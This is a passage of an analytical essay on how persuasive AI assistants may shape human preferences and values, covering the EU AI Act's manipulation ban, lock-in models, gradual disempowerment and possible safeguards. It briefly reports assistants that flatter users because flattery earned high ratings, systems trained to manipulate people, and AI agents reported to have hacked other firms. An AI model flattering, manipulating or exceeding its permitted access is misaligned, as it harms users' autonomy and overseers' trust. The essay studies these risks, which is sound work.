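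In the Commission's view, "purposefully" doesn't require intention, so the ban can cover a system that learned manipulative techniques from its training data or learned to exploit the human feedback it was trained on. An assistant that flattered people because flattery earned high ratings could therefore fall under the ban. The ban doesn't apply if the manipulation is incidental and the company has taken suitable precautions.

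The harm can be physical, psychological or financial. Authorities should judge whether it is significant by considering how severe it is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and whether it is lasting or reversible. The Commission's examples include a companion app that makes users so emotionally dependent that they may become suicidal. Under *Recital 29*, part of the Act's preamble, harm may accumulate over time, and ordinary lawful advertising isn't in itself harmful manipulation.

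The European Commission's guidelines also address true statements that mislead. They draw on EU consumer law, under which accurate information can be misleading if its presentation distorts people's decisions. So the ban might apply to some selectively presented facts that an instruction to be accurate would allow.

A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Loneliness doesn't count as such a situation, although it may make many people vulnerable to a companion app. A company that exploited loneliness could still break the general ban on manipulation.

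Suppose the nurse resigns after a year of sympathetic replies and regrets it. Losing her salary and pension might well be significant harm. It would be much harder to show that sympathy had appreciably impaired her ability to decide, since the Commission excludes lawful persuasion and minor influence. An authority would also need a plausible causal link between the assistant's techniques and her resignation, but it wouldn't have to prove what she would have done otherwise. The Commission thinks it is enough that the techniques were likely to have this effect on an average person in the group they targeted.

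### Enforcement so far

A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Because the fines are so large, the European Commission wants authorities to interpret the bans narrowly. Its guidelines aren't binding, and the authoritative interpretation is up to the EU's Court of Justice, according to *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (European Commission, 2025).

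The bans took effect in February 2025, and authorities have been able to enforce them since August of that year. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, written about a year after the bans took effect, found that no authority had yet announced any action under them. It described enforcement as highly scattered, because several national authorities can share responsibility for different bans. Denmark's digital agency, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, later reported in *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026) that it had completed its first inspections of companies for prohibited practices in September, with telemarketing among the industries it looked at.

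The best-known case under the Act concerns incidents at AI laboratories, not the manipulation of users. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that it would be the first test of the AI rules. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the EU's AI Office is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents hacked other firms, and that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies. A court probably won't decide for some time when a chatbot's influence on a user becomes illegal.

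### Does the law overlook preferences?

Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, criticised a draft of the Act for covering the manipulation of behaviour but not of preferences. They argue that behaviour and preferences affect each other, so a law that covers only one will miss some of the harm. For example, a system could distort what people want now and lead them to do something harmful much later, and the law might not apply because nothing happened straight away. The final version of the Act still refers to behaviour.

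In the fourth experiment by Costello and colleagues, Claude, Gemini and Grok raised belief in conspiracy theories by 16 to 23 points, but none of them clearly increased the share of participants who said they would post in favour of the theory. A regulator who looked only at what people said they would post would have missed most of the effect.

The Commission's guidelines partly close the gap. Under them, interfering with how people form opinions and beliefs can count as impairing their decisions, and the harm can come at any time as long as it is reasonably likely. So a system that slowly gave people a taste for dangerous diets could be illegal before anyone fell ill.

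The law still doesn't cover changes that don't lead to an identifiable harmful decision. In the 28-day ChatGPT trial, the share of people who would choose to talk to AI about personal issues rose by about 6 percentage points. If that rise continued for ten years, many people might have fewer close friends, even though they might never have made an identifiable harmful decision.

Franklin and colleagues want the Act to prohibit systems that purposefully and materially manipulate or distort preferences. This ban would be hard to apply. They count any liking or disliking as a preference and set no harm threshold, so the ban might cover a clever advert for lemonade. If courts took "purposefully" to require intention, the ban would also miss assistants that change people's preferences as a side effect of earning high ratings.

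It would be easier to require the largest companies to measure and publish how their assistants change users' preferences, because lawmakers wouldn't have to decide in advance which changes are bad. But companies could choose measures that make them look good, so outside researchers would need to design the studies or at least check them.

### What individuals can do

None of the experiments described here tested whether a habit can protect someone's preferences over months of using AI, so the evidence for individual safeguards is indirect.

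The nurse could write down what she wants from her work, and what should change her mind, before she discusses it with an assistant. People often accept a false record of their own views, so an accurate one would give her something to check against. *Constructive Alignment* reviews research suggesting that choosing changes people's preferences mostly when those preferences were weak or uncertain. If AI influence works similarly, a record would be most useful on questions she hasn't settled, which she is also least likely to write about.

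Recording goals can make them harder to give up. People tend to persist with failing plans because of what they have already put into them, and a page headed "why I love nursing" might keep her on the ward too long. So she should also write down what would change her mind.

Talking to somebody independent probably has the best evidence behind it, because the corrections in Costello and colleagues' experiments worked well. But those corrections relied on the full transcript. If the nurse only tells her sister the reasons the assistant gave her, her sister will hear the same selection of facts. It would be better to show her sister some of the conversations and ask what is missing. A nurse who has nobody to ask could give the conversations to a different AI system and ask it for the best case for staying. This is a weaker check because different models often share biases and have no first-hand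 experience of her ward.

She could also put off an irreversible decision. In the experiments on UK policy, most of the AI systems' effect had faded months later, so waiting should help, provided she doesn't keep discussing the decision with the assistant. A complete break from the assistant could help too, though it may leave her less informed. *Constructive Alignment* describes an experiment before the 2018 US elections in which people who gave up Facebook became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being, but followed the news less.

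Distrusting everything an AI system says is a poor substitute for these checks. Costello and colleagues found that people who trusted AI more were swayed more, both when it promoted conspiracy theories and when it argued against them. If trust was the reason, someone who trusted it less would be harder to mislead but also harder to correct. The nurse would do better to keep the assistant's facts about pay and health, check the ones that matter most, and ask it to argue against whatever she is inclined to do.

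## What could persuasive AI do to human values over the long run?

The nurse can check her wish to leave against her sister's opinion, her memories of the ward and the values she formed before she opened the app. A child who talks to AI systems every day, and whose friends and teachers do the same, may grow up with much less to check their own wishes against. Nobody can run an experiment on what persuasive AI will do to human values over fifty years, so researchers rely on arguments, mathematical models and a little early data.

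### Old values in new situations

Machine-learning systems often fail on inputs unlike their training data. A program that learned to recognise cows from photographs of them in fields may not recognise one on a beach. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI safety for many years, thinks human values probably have the same weakness, because people developed them in a narrow range of situations. A well-meaning AI system could give people new powers and choices faster than their moral thinking can adapt.

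In one of Dai's examples, someone playing a computer game discovers that seemingly sentient creatures have evolved in it. She has to decide whether it is all right to shut the game down, and whether it matters if she saves it first, if she ever means to resume it, or if identical creatures live in another copy. Instinct is a poor guide, because nobody's instincts developed in a world with such creatures. Keeping the game running to be safe could also be a mistake, since running something else on the computer might do far more good.

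Trying hard to give people what they want could make this worse. Researchers can test many slightly altered pictures and find some that an image-recognition program gets absurdly wrong. An AI system that searches for whatever a person finds most enjoyable or convincing could do much the same to the person, for example by finding an entertainment she can't stop watching or a wrong moral argument that almost nobody can resist.

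One objection is that people can't be wrong about what they value. If they come to prefer something in a strange new world, perhaps that is what they prefer. Dai answers that some values are more arbitrary than others. Few people would defend a value they held only because a cosmic ray had hit their brain, and he thinks a reaction to a completely alien situation may be closer to that than to a value learned in childhood. His answer is convincing for snap judgements, but less so for views that people reach after years of argument.

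Other researchers reply that people can reason explicitly, and so may notice when their instincts no longer apply. Dai agrees that reasoning and instinct can check each other. For example, instinct might stop someone from acting on a grand theory of society that calls for mass killing. But both can make the same mistake, and he suggests that Nazism and cults succeeded by exploiting such failures. He expects much more capable persuaders to exploit them more often.

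An AI system that shared a person's values might also protect those values, since few people want theirs corrupted. But it would probably take only as much care as that person wanted, and many people may never think about the problem. Even a careful system might have to ask people what they want when the question itself influences the answer.

### Deliberate corruption

Dai also worries about AI systems that change people's values on purpose. If many such systems serve different owners, each owner can gain by getting other people to adopt that owner's goals. Dai thinks it is easier to manipulate people than to protect them from manipulation. A developer can train a system to manipulate people just by checking whether they adopt the desired view or behaviour. Training a system to protect them requires a way to tell manipulation from useful discussion, and even philosophers don't agree on how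 to do that.

He also thinks that agents with simple goals have an advantage in such a contest. Members of a movement that cares only about the glory of its god, for example, see no need to learn more about what is valuable, so they can tell their AI systems to block every message that might change their minds. People who think they could be wrong can't do this without also blocking the arguments they need to correct their mistakes.

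Suppose such a movement starts with 10% of the population, loses nobody, and converts 1% of everyone else each year. It would have a majority after 59 years. Real closed movements seldom do this well, because children leave and members who avoid outside information make bad decisions. AI might weaken both limits, for instance by giving members accurate practical advice that leaves out any unwelcome ideas.

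One reply to Dai is that a system good enough to write a manipulative message should be about as good at recognising one. If an attacker writes thousands of messages and picks the one most likely to work, an equally capable defender can predict its effect and warn the target. The warning would help, but predicting that a message will change someone's mind doesn't show that the change would be bad.

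Rival AI systems might also make enforceable agreements instead of fighting over people's values. Dai points out that the terms would probably reflect how much power each side already had. If people with simple goals had been winning until then, they would get the better deal.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has a related worry that doesn't depend on persuasion. He argues that even if AI systems reliably do what their owners want, good values, such as preventing suffering, may lose out to the "locust-like" values of those who pursue growth and power for their own sake. Someone who spends part of her wealth on relieving suffering has less left to invest than someone who spends everything on growth. After enough time, the second person could control most of the world's resources.

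### When AI learns from people it has changed

Values could also drift without anyone competing to change them. Suppose an AI assistant's sympathetic replies persuade a few thousand nurses that nursing is a dead end. They say so in online forums and give high ratings to replies that agree. Developers train the next model on those posts and ratings, and the next unhappy nurse to use it reads in its reply that most nurses feel as she does. She takes this as independent evidence, although it partly reflects the earlier model's influence.

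Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026) stress in *The social consequences of AI delegation* that this feedback loop runs through people. Developers already worry about training models on text that earlier models wrote, and they can filter that text out or keep older data. But a filter can't help when people write the text themselves after AI has changed their minds.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models this kind of double counting mathematically. In the model, one AI system advises a group of people who are trying to estimate the same unknown quantity, and each person repeatedly takes noisy measurements of it. At every step, the AI combines everyone's estimates and reports the result. Each person then combines that report with their own measurements, as if it were independent of what they had already told the AI.

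In the model, λ₁ is the weight that the AI gives each person's estimate, and λ₂ is the weight that each person gives the AI's. A weight of 1 means treating the other's estimate as being as trustworthy as one's own. The group eventually reaches the truth if

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ ≤ 1

and never does if the product is greater than 1. Above this threshold, the confidence that people and the AI pass back and forth grows exponentially, while new measurements arrive at a steady rate. Early errors therefore swamp all the later evidence.

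With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough to cause lock-in. Qiu and colleagues call this a relatively weak condition, but whether it is weak depends on how much weight the AI gives each person. If the AI averages its users' views, λ₁ is 1/(N − 1) and the product is λ₂. Lock-in then happens only if people trust the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows.

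The model is also about facts, which people can measure. People might instead check their values against experience, as when the nurse goes back to her ward and finds that her colleagues are kinder than the assistant suggested. But nobody has much experience with some questions AI will raise, such as how to treat artificial minds.

Qiu and colleagues also simulated 100 people with opinions on four controversial subjects, including whether a falling population would be good for future generations. The simulated people repeatedly consulted an authority they treated as an expert, though it had learned its views from them. Their opinions converged near one end of the scale on every subject. However, the same small language model played the authority and all the simulated people, who were told by the researchers how far to trust the authority and received no new evidence. The simulation shows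 how a group could lock in an opinion, but not that real people would.

The researchers then looked for signs of the loop in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 real conversations with OpenAI's models over about a year. They arranged the concepts people mentioned in a tree, with related ones close together, and measured diversity by how widely each period's concepts were spread across it. The diversity of concepts related to morality, politics or religion fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. The trend turned downwards at all three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures suggested less diversity after a switch, but only two results were statistically significant.

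Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they aren't certain why the drops happened. People may have used the new versions for a narrower range of tasks. A person can also ask a chatbot about fewer moral subjects without changing her moral views.

A personal assistant could hold back one person's values even if it learned from nobody else. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model an assistant that learns its user's values and keeps pulling her back towards them while society changes at a steady rate. In the simplest version, the number of steps by which she lags behind society is

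(1 + α/λ) / w

Here α is the strength of the assistant's influence, λ is how fast it updates its picture of her, and w is how fast she learns from the world. With the researchers' usual settings (α = 0.1, λ = 0.1, w = 0.05), she is 40 steps behind, compared with 20 without the assistant. If the assistant updated its picture of her five times as fast, she would be 24 steps behind. She may not notice, because an assistant with the same outdated values will seem to understand her perfectly. Tomašev and colleagues call this a "trust trap", and flattery makes it harder to escape.

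In this model, falling behind society counts as a loss. Someone who kept opposing cruelty while everyone around her came to accept it would score badly, even though she would be right. Tomašev and colleagues say that they aren't making an ethical claim and that resistance can be a moral duty. Their result is still a useful warning about assistants that learn who someone is and then treat her as if she will never change.

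### Culture that no longer needs people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of the economy, culture and the state little by little, without any AI system seizing power. Each of these has served people partly because it depended on them. Culture may matter most because, as *Memetic Capture* (2026) points out, it is where people form the values they use to govern the economy and the state.

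Ideas and customs spread when people copy them, some because they are useful and others because they exploit human weaknesses. Until now, communities that adopted a ruinous idea have tended to fail, and the idea died out with them, which limited how harmful a successful idea could be. But AI systems can also write, recommend and discuss ideas. If they take over enough of this work, an idea could keep spreading no matter how much it harmed people.

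AI could also speed up cultural change. People slowly learned to be wary of spam and social media addiction, but they may not have time to learn about each new danger if AI can invent and test thousands of variations. Culture might also start to favour ideas that AI systems reproduce easily. A mostly harmless example is Sydney, a volatile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted in early 2023. Users posted the conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the character entered the training data of later models. Kulveit and colleagues report that even another company's model would adopt the character after a few lines of prompting.

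This process could begin well before AI produces culture by itself. Sharma and colleagues expect people working alone to compete first with human-AI teams. If those teams are more productive but the AI slants their work, more and more of what people read and watch will express values that its human authors don't quite hold.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that the old limit on harmful ideas may weaken, but doubts that people would lose control of culture. It argues that even if AI produces most culture, people who own most of the wealth will still decide what to pay for. People whom AI exploits will visibly do badly, and others will copy those who are flourishing. The post guesses that every human losing power, even though developers have solved the technical problem of alignment, is about a tenth as likely as a few people holding extreme power or misaligned AI causing a catastrophe.

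The argument about wealth is strong as long as people keep the wealth. Copying people who flourish is less reliable, because culture also shapes what people count as flourishing. Suppose a man's closest friend is an AI companion and he is perfectly content. His neighbours could see him as a warning or an example to follow, depending on values that their own AI companions may have influenced. The post itself describes a possible future in which people take warnings as attacks on their status and choose AI systems that play down the long-term risks.

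Critics also expect institutions to correct one another, as when the state regulates culture. Kulveit replies in *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* that each such answer is reasonable on its own, but all these institutions will come to rely less on people at the same time.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks gradual scenarios leave out resistance. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers went on strike over AI in 2023. He expects similar conflicts to slow AI's spread in some places, and perhaps to reverse it. That seems likely for jobs, because people know when they have lost one, but less likely for values, because a person who has come to like her new values has no reason to protest.

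### Haven't religion and advertising always done this?

Parents, priests and advertisers shaped people's values long before computers, and nobody ever chose their values from a neutral starting point. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) describes work that treats AI as a cultural technology, like the printing press or markets, rather than a new kind of mind. If AI is only the latest such influence, its effect on people's values may need no special explanation or remedy.

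| | Religion | Advertising | AI assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Christianity and Islam each have more than a billion followers | Reaches most people | OpenAI alone has 1.2 billion weekly users |
| Personalisation | Clergy may know their members well | Often targeted, but seldom answers back | Replies to each person, sometimes with years of memory |
| Speed | Usually spreads over generations | A campaign takes weeks or months | A company can change its assistant for everyone in a day |
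| Uniformity | Shared texts, but many local interpreters | Many competing advertisers | A few models, often with similar biases |

The number of users, from OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026), is enormous but not unprecedented. Personalisation may also matter less than people fear, judging by the five-day study of conversations about relationships.

The larger difference is that AI combines private conversation with central control. A church may have many thousands of priests who know their parishioners, but the priests will disagree about how to advise an unhappy wife, and changing their minds could take decades. A company can change how its assistant discusses marriage with all its users at once. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno note that print changed opinion over generations and left a partly visible record, whereas conversations with AI are mostly private.

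Uniformity matters because mistakes tend to cancel out only when they are independent. A thousand advisers with their own prejudices will push people in different directions, while a thousand copies of one model will push everyone the same way. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno cite experiments in which AI improved individuals' work but made it more alike. They add that varied prompts, culturally different models and ordinary distrust of machines could weaken this effect.

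AI can also make people more original. After AI discovered surprising strategies in the board game Go, human players began to find more and better new moves of their own. But a Go player soon learns whether a new move wins games. Someone who tries a new value has no comparable test, so it is less clear that AI would lead her to better values rather than just different ones.

The objection shows that outside influence on values is normal, but not that it is safe. Kulveit and colleagues mention the tobacco industry, which spent decades shaping public attitudes and government policy. People took a long time to resist this influence, even though they could see the advertisements.

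### AI advisers that guard against other AI

A personal AI adviser could read messages and adverts before its user does and warn her about manipulation. It would have to be about as capable as the systems it guarded against, work for her rather than an advertiser, and be cheap enough for everyone. If it blocked anything likely to change her mind, it would keep out good arguments too and lock in her present values. A better adviser would let most messages and adverts through, with a note on who sent them and what they leave out.

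She would also have to trust the adviser, which could influence her more than anything it blocked. She could ask another AI system to check it, but then something would have to check that system, and so on.

Adding more advisers to catch manipulative messages soon stops helping if they all share a blind spot. Suppose each adviser misses 10% of these messages. If two advisers err independently, both will miss only 1%. But if half of each adviser's misses come from the shared blind spot, two advisers will both miss just over 5%, and a hundred will still all miss 5%.

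People face the same regress with doctors, since each doctor could need another doctor to check them. They solve it by relying on different kinds of checks, such as second opinions, published results and courts that punish negligence. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno warn that AI advice may have no such safeguards, because users can't follow the system's reasoning and no professional is accountable for it. A trustworthy guardian would need outside audits and a company legally liable for disloyalty, and its user would need some friends who don't use it.

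### Keeping AI out of questions of value

Society could instead let AI help with facts and leave questions of value to people. The assistant could explain the nurse's pension, for instance, but not discuss whether she should leave nursing. This requires a workable line between facts and values, but even true statements about burnout and pay can favour one answer. It also requires nearly every developer to comply, or people will switch to a system that discusses values. The restriction would most hurt people who have nobody else to talk to.

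A complete ban might not work, because people repeat ideas they get from AI systems. A person who wanted to avoid all AI influence would have to avoid other people too. Dai thinks this isolation would greatly harm the person's moral development.

Somebody would also have to enforce the limits. Kulveit and colleagues warn that a state that could decide what AI may say about values would gain unprecedented control over how its citizens understand the world, including how they see the state. A narrower rule might allow AI to discuss any moral question but forbid anyone to use it to secretly promote a value to millions of people. Officials could still abuse that rule, but the risk would be smaller because they would have less to decide.

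*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects to a general policy of keeping decisions from AI, because humans are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and well-aligned AI might decide better. AI could also have better judgement about values. But people would need a way to recognise that its judgement was better, and finding its arguments convincing isn't enough if it can make bad arguments convincing too.

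### AI that helps people reflect

An assistant could also help the nurse think without telling her what to conclude. It might ask what she would miss about the ward, or point out that two of her reasons conflict. To build such an assistant, developers would need some account of good reflection and a measure of success other than whether users enjoyed using it.

A person could feel she had thought deeply when she had only followed a path an AI assistant laid out. An AI system that is good at finding questions that help people think will probably also be good at finding questions that steer them toward a particular conclusion. Dai also worries that AI will speed up technology more than moral philosophy. Engineers can test whether an engine works, but nobody has a comparable test for an ethical argument, so it is harder to train AI to produce good ones.

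Developers could at least test such an assistant on people who start with opposite views. If they all end up agreeing with the company that made it, the assistant may be preaching to them. If they all become more certain of their original views, it is probably flattering them. Neither result would be conclusive, because the company's view might be correct, and some people have good reasons for becoming more certain.

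### Leaving the future to human reflection

Some alignment researchers hope to avoid deciding now what the long-term future should be like. In one version of this plan, AI systems compete on people's behalf by earning money, gathering resources and keeping their owners safe. Meanwhile, people take as long as they need to work out what they want, then tell the AI systems how to use those resources. In another version, AI predicts what people would conclude if they could think in a safe and familiar place, protected from manipulation.

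These plans are attractive because nobody has to get the answer right the first time. But their results are limited by how well people reflect. An AI system that faithfully carried out people's conclusions would do so even if someone had manipulated them into those conclusions. Linch (2026), in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, describes this as one way persuasion could be catastrophic without an AI takeover, since it could entrench preferences that better reflection would never have produced.

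Following human preferences isn't automatically good, because some humans, as Dale and Saad point out, are sociopaths and sadists. We can hope that people would abandon their worst preferences after enough thought, but a flattering assistant might only make a sadist better at defending his preferences.

It is also hard to protect people's reflection from manipulation without damaging it. People need to hear one another's arguments, even though everyone who makes an argument has some reason to slant it. Thinking alone would protect them from manipulation but would also stop them from learning from each other. Competition between communities may do some good too, because those that reason badly tend to lose out to those that see the world more accurately. If AI systems protected every community's resources regardless of how well it reasoned, a community could go on reasoning badly indefinitely.

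One partial safeguard would be to have several groups reflect separately, some with different AI advisers and at least one with none, and compare their conclusions before anyone did anything irreversible. Agreement would be reassuring if the groups had started with different values and their advisers didn't share the same biases. Disagreement would be a reason to wait, but a group that was gaining power in the meantime might refuse.
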